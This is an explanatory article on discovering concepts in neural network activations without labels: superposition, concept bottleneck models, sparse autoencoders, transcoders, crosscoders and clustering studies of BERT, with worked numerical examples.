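# Discovering concepts in neural network activations without labels, and building them into network design

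## Concepts in a network's activations, and what it means to feed them back

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by computing long lists of numbers. Training determines what these lists contain, and nobody specifies in advance what any entry will mean. Interpretability researchers try to find out. Some search the lists for concepts, meaning properties of inputs that people can recognise and describe, such as "legal text" or "dog's head". They do this without using examples labelled with those concepts. A further step is to build the structure they find into a network, so that the network's computation has to run through it.

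### Layers, neurons and activation vectors

A layer takes the list of numbers from the previous layer, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry and usually applies a simple non-linear function to each result. A common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, define a neuron as one entry of a layer's output, and its activation as the value of that entry for a given input. The activation vector is the list of all the activations in a layer. If the layer has d neurons, this vector is a point in a d-dimensional space called the activation space.

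An image classifier computes one activation vector per image, or one per patch of the image, at a given layer. A language model computes one per token (a word or part of a word) at every layer. Inputs with similar properties tend to have vectors that are close together. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of different cats, which all score highly on "furriness" and "pointy-earedness", so their vectors form a cat region.

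Some neurons stand for a single concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, that detect curves. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

A neuron can be polysemantic simply because of how the concept directions are oriented relative to the neuron axes. Suppose a layer has two neurons, each responding to one concept. If the two concept directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both concepts, but the directions remain at right angles, and rotating them back restores one concept per neuron with nothing lost. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to distinguish the behaviour of neurons from the geometry of concepts.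 Whether the neuron axes matter depends on the layer. They matter to the computation where a ReLU acts on each entry separately, and Elhage and colleagues call such a basis "privileged". Nothing singles out the axes in a language model's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

Crowding also makes neurons polysemantic. If a layer holds more concepts than it has neurons, they cannot have a neuron each.

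### Concepts as directions

Both cases suggest looking at directions in activation space, meaning fixed mixtures of neurons, in place of single neurons. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents concepts in this way. In symbols, the activation vector for an input x is approximately

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … ,

where wⱼ is the direction for concept j and ρⱼ(x) is the strength of that concept in the input. A French sentence about a dog would then produce roughly the "French" direction plus the "dog" direction, plus whatever else the sentence contains. If the hypothesis is right, an analyst can measure a concept by projecting the activation vector onto a direction, and can strengthen it by adding more of the direction.

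The early evidence came from word embeddings, vectors that stand for single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". This evidence was patchy. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report that one set of embeddings, GloVe, solved 75% of such analogies on an early test but under 30% on a larger one. They also separate a strong version of the hypothesis (all the features a network uses are directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong version has clear counterexamples. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and a recurrent network stored the position of a token in concentric shells. The weak version is hard to refute, so Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis. They find that much of the literature assumes it to justify linear tools.

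The answer can also depend on how the concepts are defined. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from activation vectors, on a model of the board game Othello. Probes for "black stone" against "white stone" reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone", with the same board and network, reached 99% at the fourth layer.

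### Three concepts in two dimensions

Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions, by directions that overlap. A feature here is a direction (or a region, or a unit) that someone proposes as a candidate concept. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the idea with colours. Give red, green and blue one unit vector each in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

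The inner product of any two of the directions is −1/2. We can read the concepts back by taking the inner product of the activation vector with each direction and setting negative results to zero, as a ReLU does.

| Active concepts | Activation vector | Inner products | Readouts after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| red and green | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
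| red, green and blue | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one concept active, the readout is exact because the ReLU removes the negative interference. With two active at equal strength, it identifies the right pair but halves their values. With two active at unequal strengths, the weaker one can disappear from the readout. If red has strength 1 and green 0.4, green's inner product is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which the ReLU sets to zero. A better decoder could still recover both values, since Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that each vector in the plane corresponds to only one combination of strengths when at most two colours are active. No decoder can recover three equally active concepts, because they cancel to the zero vector, which the layer also produces when nothing is active.

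The scheme is therefore tolerable only if concepts rarely occur together. If each of the three concepts is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then exactly one is active on about 2.9% of inputs and two or more on about 0.03%. The readout is then wrong on about 1% of the inputs where any concept is active. If each concept were active half the time, the readout would be wrong on half of all inputs.

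Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces such arrangements by itself. They trained a small network to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

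How far this carries over to large networks is an open question. Elhage and colleagues themselves called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and Barez, Wu and colleagues still treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). They point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because they can arise even when a layer has room for every feature.

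The number of neurons a layer needs also depends on the decoder. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, where the concepts add up as vectors, from linear accessibility, where a linear probe can read each one off. A concept can be represented linearly without being linearly accessible. If at most k of m concepts are active at once, a width on the order of k log(m/k) is enough for a non-linear decoder, while a linear decoder needs a width that grows nearly as k². Ignoring logarithms, ten times as many simultaneous concepts therefore require about ten times as many neurons with a non-linear decoder and nearly a hundred times as many with a linear one.

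### What "unsupervised" leaves out

The older way to find a concept's direction starts from labeled examples. For stripes, for example, an analyst collects images with and without them and fits a linear classifier to the images' activation vectors. Every concept needs its own labeled examples, and *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) gives the effort this takes as the reason for turning to unsupervised discovery, which uses activation vectors without concept labels.

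Concept discovery without concept labels may still benefit from other labels. The network under study has often learned from task labels such as "crow" or "sparrow", and *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) classes a model's concepts as unsupervised even when task labels influence what the model learns. Discovery methods also make assumptions about the form a concept takes. A sparse autoencoder assumes that every activation vector is a sum of a few directions out of many, while clustering assumes that a concept is a group of neighbouring vectors. A method will distort or miss any concept that doesn't have the assumed form.

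People are needed again at the end, because the method returns directions or groups without names. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) notes that someone must still label them by hand, and that some of the groups may make no sense to a person. Language models can now propose names too, which saves labour, but those names may not fit either.

The label-free concept bottleneck, as *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) describes it, uses the language model GPT-3 to write a list of concepts for each class and then matches image features to the list. Nobody annotates images, but the method does not discover concepts in the network, because the list is written before anyone looks inside it.

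### The concept bottleneck

The standard design for making a network compute through concepts is the concept bottleneck model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues write it as f(g(x)) in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). An encoder g maps the input x to a short list of concept values, one unit per concept, and a usually simple predictor f maps that list to the answer, so the prediction depends on the input only through the concept layer.

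In this original form, every training example has concept labels as well as the answer. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays that radiologists had graded for ten signs, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. They also used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 attributes such as wing colour. Because the bird labels were noisy, the researchers replaced them with a majority vote per species, so every crow in the training data had the same attributes. They tried training the two parts separately, in sequence and jointly.

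The bottleneck reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all. On the X-rays, the joint version had a slightly lower error in grading arthritis than an ordinary network (a root mean square error of 0.418, compared with 0.441). On the birds, it misclassified 19.9% of images, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. The benefit is that a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that one value, and the prediction changes accordingly.

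Whether editing concepts changes a network's answer depends on where they sit in the network. Koh and colleagues also trained a network to predict the bird attributes alongside the species. It had the lowest error of the networks compared, 16.2%, but editing its attribute predictions doesn't change its answer, because the network doesn't use them to predict the species.

### Ways of feeding structure back

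Methods for putting recovered structure into a network also differ in where they put it. The least intrusive method leaves a trained network unchanged and fits a new classifier on top that takes only the discovered concepts as input. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) uses this method. Its concepts come from a layer of an already trained image model, and people name them afterwards by looking at the images that activate each one most. The resulting explanations hold for the new classifier, but the original one may have worked differently.

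Discovered concepts can instead be used in the training objective, for example as a reward or penalty for activating some feature. They may play no part after training. As with the side task on bird attributes, this can change what the network learns without forcing it to compute its answers from the concepts.

Training a concept layer together with the rest of the network is a more thorough change. In *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, Barbiero (2026) diagrams one such language model, Steerling-8B, whose concept layer has one set of units trained with labels and another trained without them. He also observes that a sparse encoder and a concept bottleneck perform the same operation, a matrix multiplication followed by a non-linearity. They differ in their training objective and in how their units get their meaning. Labels give the bottleneck's units their meaning at the start,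 whereas people interpret the sparse encoder's units afterwards.

Finally, a designer can constrain the weights, units or layers directly, without a list of concepts, by forcing most weights to zero, allowing only a few units to be active at once, or dividing the network into modules.

A constraint of this last sort feeds back a general property, whereas a classifier built on a discovered "dog's head" direction feeds back a particular concept. Barez and colleagues distinguish similarly between semantic constraints, which specify the concepts, and structural ones such as sparsity and modularity. They place discovery on the structural side because the classic bottleneck fixes its concepts beforehand, though they also mention newer methods that take the concepts from activations. The distinction affects what an experiment can show. If a network trained with sparse weights is easy to read, that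 is evidence for sparsity as a design rule, but not for any dictionary of features extracted from an earlier network, because the new network never received that dictionary and may have learned different concepts.

Both approaches address a weakness of post-hoc methods, which analyse a network after training and leave it unchanged. Such a method can describe the activations well but miss what the network uses. Shi and colleagues stress that a feature with a good verbal description may play no part in the computation. The network may also represent a concept poorly. When Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to an ordinary bird classifier, the probes got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3.1% for the joint bottleneck.

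If a network is designed so that its prediction must pass through a concept unit, that unit is on the path of the computation, but it may not represent the concept it is named after. Koh and colleagues warn that editing a concept value is informative only if the unit tracks the true concept. A unit can also carry information that isn't part of that concept, which is called leakage. A bottleneck loses accuracy when its list of concepts omits something the task needs. Sparsity also reduces accuracy, although Barez and colleagues argue that larger models can recover that loss.

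## Sparse dictionary learning on activations

In the colour example, the three directions were known. An analyst studying a real network has only its activation vectors, and must work out the directions and how strongly each is present in each vector. Sparse dictionary learning solves for both together.

### The objective

From here on, x stands for an activation vector and no longer for the input that produced it. The method looks for a dictionary D, a matrix whose columns are the directions, and for a code z for each x, a list with one strength per direction, such that

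x ≈ Dz, with few non-zero entries in z.

A code's L0 is its number of non-zero entries. A dictionary normally has more directions than x has entries, which means many codes can rebuild the same x. Sparsity is the criterion for choosing among them.

L0 itself is awkward to train on. It stays the same when an entry changes slightly, so it gives gradient descent no hint about which way to go. The usual substitute is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and the loss becomes

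‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where λ sets how much reconstruction error a sparser code is worth. The directions must have a fixed length, usually 1. Barez and colleagues explain why: training could otherwise make every direction longer and every strength smaller, which would lower the penalty without making any entry zero.

Take three directions of length 1 in a plane, and one vector to rebuild:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), x = (3, 4).

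The codes (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both rebuild x exactly. Their L1 norms are 7 and 5, so the second code has the lower penalty, and it also uses fewer directions. But with λ = 1 the loss is lowest at (0, 0, 4.5), because reducing the third strength from 5 to 4.5 adds 0.25 to the squared error and lowers the penalty by 0.5. Codes found with an L1 penalty therefore underestimate how strongly a feature is present, an error known as shrinkage.

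The TopK rule avoids shrinkage by keeping the k largest entries of the code, setting the rest to zero, and training on the reconstruction error alone. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) adopted it partly because the designer can set the number of active entries directly, without searching for a suitable λ.

### From natural images to language models

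Sparse dictionary learning comes from neuroscience. In 1996 Olshausen and Field decomposed natural images into sparse sums of learned directions, which resembled the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. Signal-processing researchers meanwhile worked on ways to pick a few directions from a given dictionary, and then on ways to learn the dictionary as well. K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006, alternates between finding codes with the dictionary held fixed and updating the directions one at a time.

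*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) describes sparse dictionary learning as one optimisation problem nested inside another. The inner problem, finding a vector's code, has no closed-form solution, so classical methods search iteratively for each vector's code. That is too slow for the billions of vectors a language model produces. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with an encoder, a learned function that computes the code in one step.

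*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) reports that researchers first applied SAEs to small language models in 2023, after polysemanticity had hindered attempts to explain single neurons. In 2024, Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained them on GPT-4.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained on the activation vectors of a larger one. Its hidden layer has one unit, called a latent, for each direction in the dictionary.

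The analyst first chooses a place in the model and records the activation vectors there over a large body of text. Gao and colleagues used the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and trained on 40 billion tokens. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs at three places in every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models: the output of the attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens; the output of the MLP sublayer, which processes each token's vector separately; and the residual stream after both. For the chat versions, they fine-tuned the SAEs on the models' own replies to user prompts, because web text may not bring out what a chat model does in conversation.

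The encoder then computes the code

z = σ(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc).

Each row of the matrix W_enc gives the vector's score on one latent, the b terms are learned constants, and σ is one of several rules that make the code sparse.

| Rule | Latents that stay active | What the designer tunes |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | all with a positive score | λ |
| TopK | the k highest-scoring for each vector | k |
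| BatchTopK | the highest-scoring across a batch, k per vector on average | k |
| JumpReLU | those above a threshold learned for each latent | penalty on L0 |
| Gated | those that a separate set of weights switches on | λ |

BatchTopK lets a complicated token have more active latents than a simple one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so that a vector's code doesn't depend on the rest of its batch. The gated version calculates separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and applies the L1 penalty only to the first calculation, which reduces shrinkage. JumpReLU leaves scores above the threshold unchanged and sets the others to zero. Because this is a sudden step, its designers train the thresholds with an approximate gradient. Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU has achieved the best reconstruction at a given sparsity but needs the most tuning, and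 that such gains do not reliably make the dictionary more useful for other purposes.

The decoder reconstructs the vector as x̂ = W_dec z + b, and the columns of W_dec are the dictionary. Each latent has an encoder row that detects the feature and a decoder column that gives the feature's direction. The two can differ after training.

Many latents in large SAEs go unused. A latent that never fires contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it receives no gradient that could revive it. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activity. They found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, so they started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added an auxiliary loss. As the appendix to *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) explains, this loss gives dead latents a gradient again by training them to reconstruct the error that the live ones leave.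 In the largest GPT-4 autoencoder, which had 16 million latents, only 7% were dead.

The auxiliary loss is less effective when codes are very sparse. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on synthetic data, dead latents increased at about 15 active latents per vector even with this loss. Most of them still fired occasionally, and the researchers suspect that training had settled into a poor solution.

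### One pass or several

An encoder that computes all its scores at once can count the same part of an input twice. Suppose it scores each direction in the example by its inner product with x = (3, 4), which gives 3, 4 and 5. If it keeps the two largest, the code is (0, 4, 5), which reconstructs x as (3, 8). The error arises because d₂ and d₃ overlap. Their inner product is 0.8, so d₃ at strength 5 already accounts for all of d₂'s score of 4.

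Matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang introduced in 1993, chooses one direction at a time. It begins with d₃, which has the highest score, and subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) from x. Nothing remains, so d₃ alone reconstructs x exactly. In general, each round scores the directions against what the earlier rounds left, and the error never grows.

A trained encoder can avoid some of these errors, because its weights may differ from the dictionary directions. A JumpReLU threshold between 4 and 5 would also solve this case. But Costa and colleagues point out that recovery in one pass is guaranteed in theory only if the directions overlap little. They argue that ordinary SAEs therefore favour dictionaries of nearly perpendicular directions, whether or not the concepts in the data are nearly perpendicular.

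To test this, they built an SAE whose encoder runs matching pursuit and compared it with four one-pass SAEs on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. With 1,000 directions, the matching pursuit SAE had the lowest reconstruction error at every sparsity level tested. With ten active directions, it also kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off. Its directions overlapped more across the whole dictionary, but those it chose for any one image overlapped less. The directions it used most strongly looked like whole digits, and later rounds added pen strokes. Handwritten digits are very different from language-model activations, and the sequential search takes more computation than a single pass, so the result is better evidence of a bias in ordinary SAEs than of a practical replacement for them.

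Matching pursuit can also reconstruct x exactly from the wrong features. Suppose that x is really 2d₁ + d₃ = (2.6, 0.8). Matching pursuit takes d₁ with strength 2.6 and then d₂ with strength 0.8. This reconstructs x exactly, but it includes d₂, which was absent, and misses d₃. The L1 criterion does better here because the true code, (2, 0, 1), has the smallest L1 norm of all the exact codes.

### Naming latents and testing them

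Researchers usually name a latent by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and looking for what they share. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 ten such passages per latent, with the strength of each activation marked, and asked for a summary of under 20 words.

Top examples can suggest a description that is too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a latent that fires on "stop" at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The description "stop" covers every case in which the latent fires, so it scores well on a test that mainly rewards recall, the share of real activations that the description predicts. But it has poor precision, the share of predicted activations that are real. The problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, because their latents are more specific. Measuring precision with a language model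 also takes a lot of compute, so Gao and colleagues used simple text patterns as explanations. The results varied widely between two latents, with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56 for one, and 0.06 and 0.05 for the other.

Researchers test whether the model uses a named feature by changing the latent's value, putting the altered reconstruction back into the model and observing the output. Barez and colleagues suggest checking whether removing the feature removes a behaviour, whether activating it alone produces that behaviour, and whether it affects anything else.

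He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran such a test on Alibaba's Qwen3 chat models. They passed one refused request for hacking instructions through a model, noted which latents fired often and strongly on the reply, and used selected ones to push the models towards refusing requests, including harmless ones. The latents affected the output, but the test counted any reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, so it can't distinguish a change in the model's decision from a change in its wording.

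Removing latents can also mislead, because a large effect may come from how the SAE happened to divide up one direction rather than from an important concept. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that deleting a single latent from a GPT-2 SAE could raise perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 17%. GPT-2, like many language models, has a few enormous activation values, which put most of the variance along one direction. An SAE can rebuild that direction from several latents whose other components cancel, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) add up to (2, 0). Deleting one of these latents leaves the unwanted components of the others uncancelled. Across four models, removing only the components outside the dominant direction reproduced 88–100% of the average damage from deleting the most important latents.

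### Transcoders

An SAE describes the vectors at one place in the model and leaves open how the model computed them. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder but a different target. It takes the input x of an MLP sublayer and learns to rebuild that sublayer's output y:

y ≈ W_dec σ(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec.

A transcoder's latents represent steps in the MLP's computation. McDougall and colleagues explain that transcoders make it easier to trace a computation through the layers because, with the attention patterns held fixed, the direct connection between two transcoder latents is linear, so an analyst can calculate how much one contributes to the other. They also trained skip transcoders, which add a term W_skip x to capture the linear part of the MLP's behaviour, while the latents account for the rest.

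In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent that reads from one layer can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A feature that persists through ten layers then needs one latent instead of ten. However, each layer's latents need a separate decoder for every layer they write to, so the number of weights grows with the square of the depth.

Researchers can replace all the MLPs with such a transcoder and run the result as a substitute for the original model. Barez and colleagues report that in an 18-layer model, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half the prompts. The substitute can match the original exactly on a given prompt only if the analyst copies over the original's attention patterns and normalisation factors and corrects the remaining error at every layer. Even when it runs inside the model, a transcoder is still a post-hoc approximation,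 because the rest of the network was not trained with it.

### Crosscoders and the formation of concepts

A crosscoder rebuilds several sets of activation vectors from one shared code. The sets may come from different layers, different models or different moments in the training of one model. If s labels the set,

z = σ(Σₛ W_encˢ xˢ + b_enc), x̂ˢ = W_decˢ z + b_decˢ.

For a given token, each feature has one strength across all sets but a separate direction in each. The crosscoder matches features across sets during training, whereas someone who trained a separate SAE on each set would have to match them afterwards.

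Ge and colleagues used crosscoders to follow concepts through pretraining. They took 32 snapshots of each of two Pythia models, open language models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, from the random starting weights to step 143,000. They recorded a middle layer's activations on the same text at every snapshot. The largest crosscoder for the smaller model had 98,304 features.

Ge and colleagues measured how far a feature had developed at a snapshot by the length of its direction there. The sparsity penalty includes this length, so training shrinks the direction at snapshots where it doesn't help the reconstruction. As a check, they trained linear probes to predict from each snapshot's activations whether a feature fires. The probes made fewer errors where the direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and error.

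Some features were already present at step 0, when the network's weights were random, so a dictionary can evidently find features that depend more on the text and the architecture than on training. These features dipped around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Most other features began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and some gradually, and then usually lasted. Before then, the model had mainly learned how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur.

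Simpler features tended to appear first. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which fire when a token recurs and help predict the token that followed it the first time, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The trend was weaker across 100 randomly chosen features of all kinds. Claude Sonnet 4's ratings of their complexity correlated at 0.31 with when the features peaked, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation.

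Ge and colleagues also tested whether the models used these features. On sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb must agree with a noun further back, removing a few tens of features disrupted the smaller model's performance, and keeping only a few tens restored it. Features for plural nouns formed before those that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk". This evidence is causal but limited to simple grammatical and copying tasks at a single layer.

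A second crosscoder study, *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), compared two or three snapshots at a time and found a similar progression. Early features detected particular tokens or pieces of words, such as the "-ans" in "vans". Later features responded to whole groups, such as nouns formed from verbs, and this change continued after the model's accuracy had stopped rising. When the snapshots were far apart in training, the shared code fitted less well, with more dead features and reconstructions that harmed the model's predictions more.

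### How good the large dictionaries are

Researchers can now download dictionaries for many open models. These include Gemma Scope 2, the SAEs from He and colleagues, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers every layer of seven Qwen models.

| Release | Models | Latents per SAE | Typical active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 |
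| *Qwen-Scope* | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 16,000 or 65,000 | 80 or 160 |

A larger dictionary is not always better. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends SAEs with 262,000 latents, of which 30 to 60 are active at a time, to most people who want to find features linked to a behaviour. But He et al. found that on attention outputs, their 65,000-latent SAEs preserved the model's performance less consistently than their 16,000-latent ones. They suspect that the larger dictionary split features into less consistent fragments, or that specific features absorbed cases that belonged to general ones.

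The most common measure of reconstruction is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE explains. Delisle and Tan show that this measure can hide large errors when most of the variance lies along one direction. For example, if 99% of the variance lies along one direction and the SAE reconstructs that part perfectly, an overall error of 0.2% means that it misses 20% of the remaining variance. The SAEs they trained for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The effect is smaller in released dictionaries. In Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the dominant direction is about twice the overall error. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the error outside this direction fell by about a third in the Qwen model and by under 5% in the others they tested.

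Another measure is how much worse the model predicts text when its activations are replaced with their reconstructions. Researchers often report this as "loss recovered", on a scale where 0 means no better than setting the activations to zero and 1 means no increase in loss. Zeroing a residual stream increases the loss so much that high scores are easy to get. If the normal loss is 2 and zeroing raises it to 12, a score of 0.98 still means a loss of 2.2. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4 with the reconstructions in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

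Interpretability scores are even harder to compare. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an automatic interpretability score of 0.87 for a 64,000-latent SAE on Qwen3-8B, with 87 active latents and 0.989 of the loss recovered. Training on a hundredth of the data lowered the score only to 0.85 and the recovered loss to 0.984. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) trained SAEs on the same model that preserved its outputs about as well, but the standard SAE scored 20% on a test in which a language model describes a latent and then predicts its activity. The two tests use different scales, so the gap doesn't show that one dictionary is worse, and a score is of little use as a measure of interpretability unless one knows how the test works.

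Good reconstruction and high sparsity together don't guarantee interpretable features. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case of an infinitely large dictionary with a direction for every possible vector. It could reconstruct each vector perfectly with one active latent, but it would reveal no structure. K-means clustering also assigns each vector to a single dictionary entry, but it uses only a small number of entries.

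## Clustering and matrix factorisation of activations

K-means clustering is the simplest way to build a dictionary. The analyst chooses a number k and places k starting points, called centroids, among the activation vectors. The algorithm assigns each vector to its nearest centroid, moves every centroid to the average of its vectors, and repeats these steps until the assignments stop changing. In the notation x ≈ Dz, the centroids are the columns of D. Each code z has one entry equal to 1 and zeros elsewhere. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) equivalently describes each code as a column of the identity matrix.

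Unlike an SAE, k-means therefore cannot combine concepts or represent how strongly each one is present. Suppose that "French" adds (3, 0) to an activation vector and "dog" adds (0, 3). An SAE can rebuild the vector of a French sentence about a dog, (3, 3), by adding two directions. K-means needs a third centroid for the combination, and the result does not show that this centroid is related to the other two. Ten concepts that can occur in any combination need only ten directions, but up to 1,024 centroids. If "French" is present at half strength, (1.5, 0), k-means either represents it with some error or needs another centroid.

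### Merging clusters into a tree

K-means returns a flat list of groups. Agglomerative clustering returns a tree: it starts with every vector in a cluster of its own and merges two clusters at a time. Ward's rule picks the merge that adds least to the total squared distance between the vectors and their centroids, which is also the quantity that k-means tries to reduce. For clusters of n₁ and n₂ vectors with centroids c₁ and c₂, the merge costs

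n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) × ‖c₁ − c₂‖².

Take four points on a line, at 0, 1, 5 and 7.

| Merge | Cluster sizes | Distance between centroids | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 with 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 with 7 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| {0, 1} with {5, 7} | 2 and 2 | 5.5 | 30.25 |

The jump from 2 to 30.25 suggests stopping at two clusters. The values for the three merges add up to 32.75, the sum of the four points' squared distances from their average.

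Under Ward's rule, merging larger clusters adds more to the within-cluster sum of squares. Merging two single vectors at a distance of 2 adds 2, while merging two clusters of 100 vectors each, with means the same distance apart, adds 200. The rule therefore tends to produce compact clusters of similar size, and it may split an elongated group into pieces. Researchers also apply agglomerative clustering to a classifier's weights, for instance to build neural-backed decision trees.

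### Latent concepts in BERT

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) used Ward clustering on BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google, to see which groups the model forms by itself. Most earlier studies had tested whether a model encodes categories that linguists had already defined.

They drew 250,000 sentences from 2018 news text. Memory limited how much text they could cluster, because the method stores the distance between every pair of vectors, which takes about 400 gigabytes for 200,000 vectors. They left out function words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times, which reduced about 5 million tokens to 210,000. They then formed 1,000 clusters per layer, a number they chose by trial after two standard ways of choosing it gave unreliable results.

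Three annotators examined 279 clusters from the last layer and judged 243 (87%) meaningful. The test was lenient because any shared property counted, such as a suffix or a sport. The annotators also examined 187 pairs of neighbouring clusters in the tree and judged that 142 made sense as a single larger group.

To compare the clusters with known categories, Dalvi and colleagues tagged the words automatically and counted a match when at least 90% of a cluster's words had the same tag. Of the 1,000 last-layer clusters, 30% matched a part of speech and 23% matched a casing category, such as an initial capital. No other set of categories matched more than about 10%. When they merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad classes, the share of clusters that matched rose from 30% to 50%. Many of the clusters that had failed to match therefore contained words with different tags from the same broad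 class.

Some of BERT's clusters were more specific than any of the standard categories. Decimal numbers used as percentages and those used for sums of money formed separate but neighbouring clusters in the tree. Other clusters grouped animals by whether they live on land, live in the sea or fly. One cluster put "housekeeper", "maid" and "nanny" together with words for mothers and aunts, even where the sentence didn't indicate anyone's sex. A list of categories drawn up in advance would probably have missed this association. The clusters show which words BERT places close together, but not whether it uses the groupings to make predictions.

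Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the matching on seven models and averaged the results over each model's layers. The share of clusters that matched a known category ranged from 43.6% in XLNet to 72.4% in XLM-R, a multilingual model. XLM-R splits words into many short pieces, and a large part of its matches came from clusters of words that share a string of letters, which makes its high figure less impressive. XLNet had the lowest share but outperforms BERT on a standard set of language tasks, so agreement with linguists' categories is a poor guide to how capable a model is.

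### Image segments and image parts

Whole images are unsuitable for k-means because a photograph usually shows several things at once. ACE (Automatic Concept-based Explanations), which Ghorbani and colleagues published in 2019, therefore divides photographs of one class, such as police vans, into segments at several scales. It enlarges each segment to the size of a full image, the network computes an activation vector for each one, and k-means groups the vectors. One cluster might contain wheels and another stretches of road.

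ACE then measures how much each cluster matters to the network's classification. It fits a linear classifier to separate the cluster's vectors from those of random images, which gives a direction in activation space. It then counts how many photographs of the class would get a higher class score if their activations moved slightly in that direction. The method assumes that a concept fits inside one segment, which is true of wheels and fur but not of an arrangement of objects. Another limitation is that an enlarged segment on a plain background is unlike the images the network was trained on.

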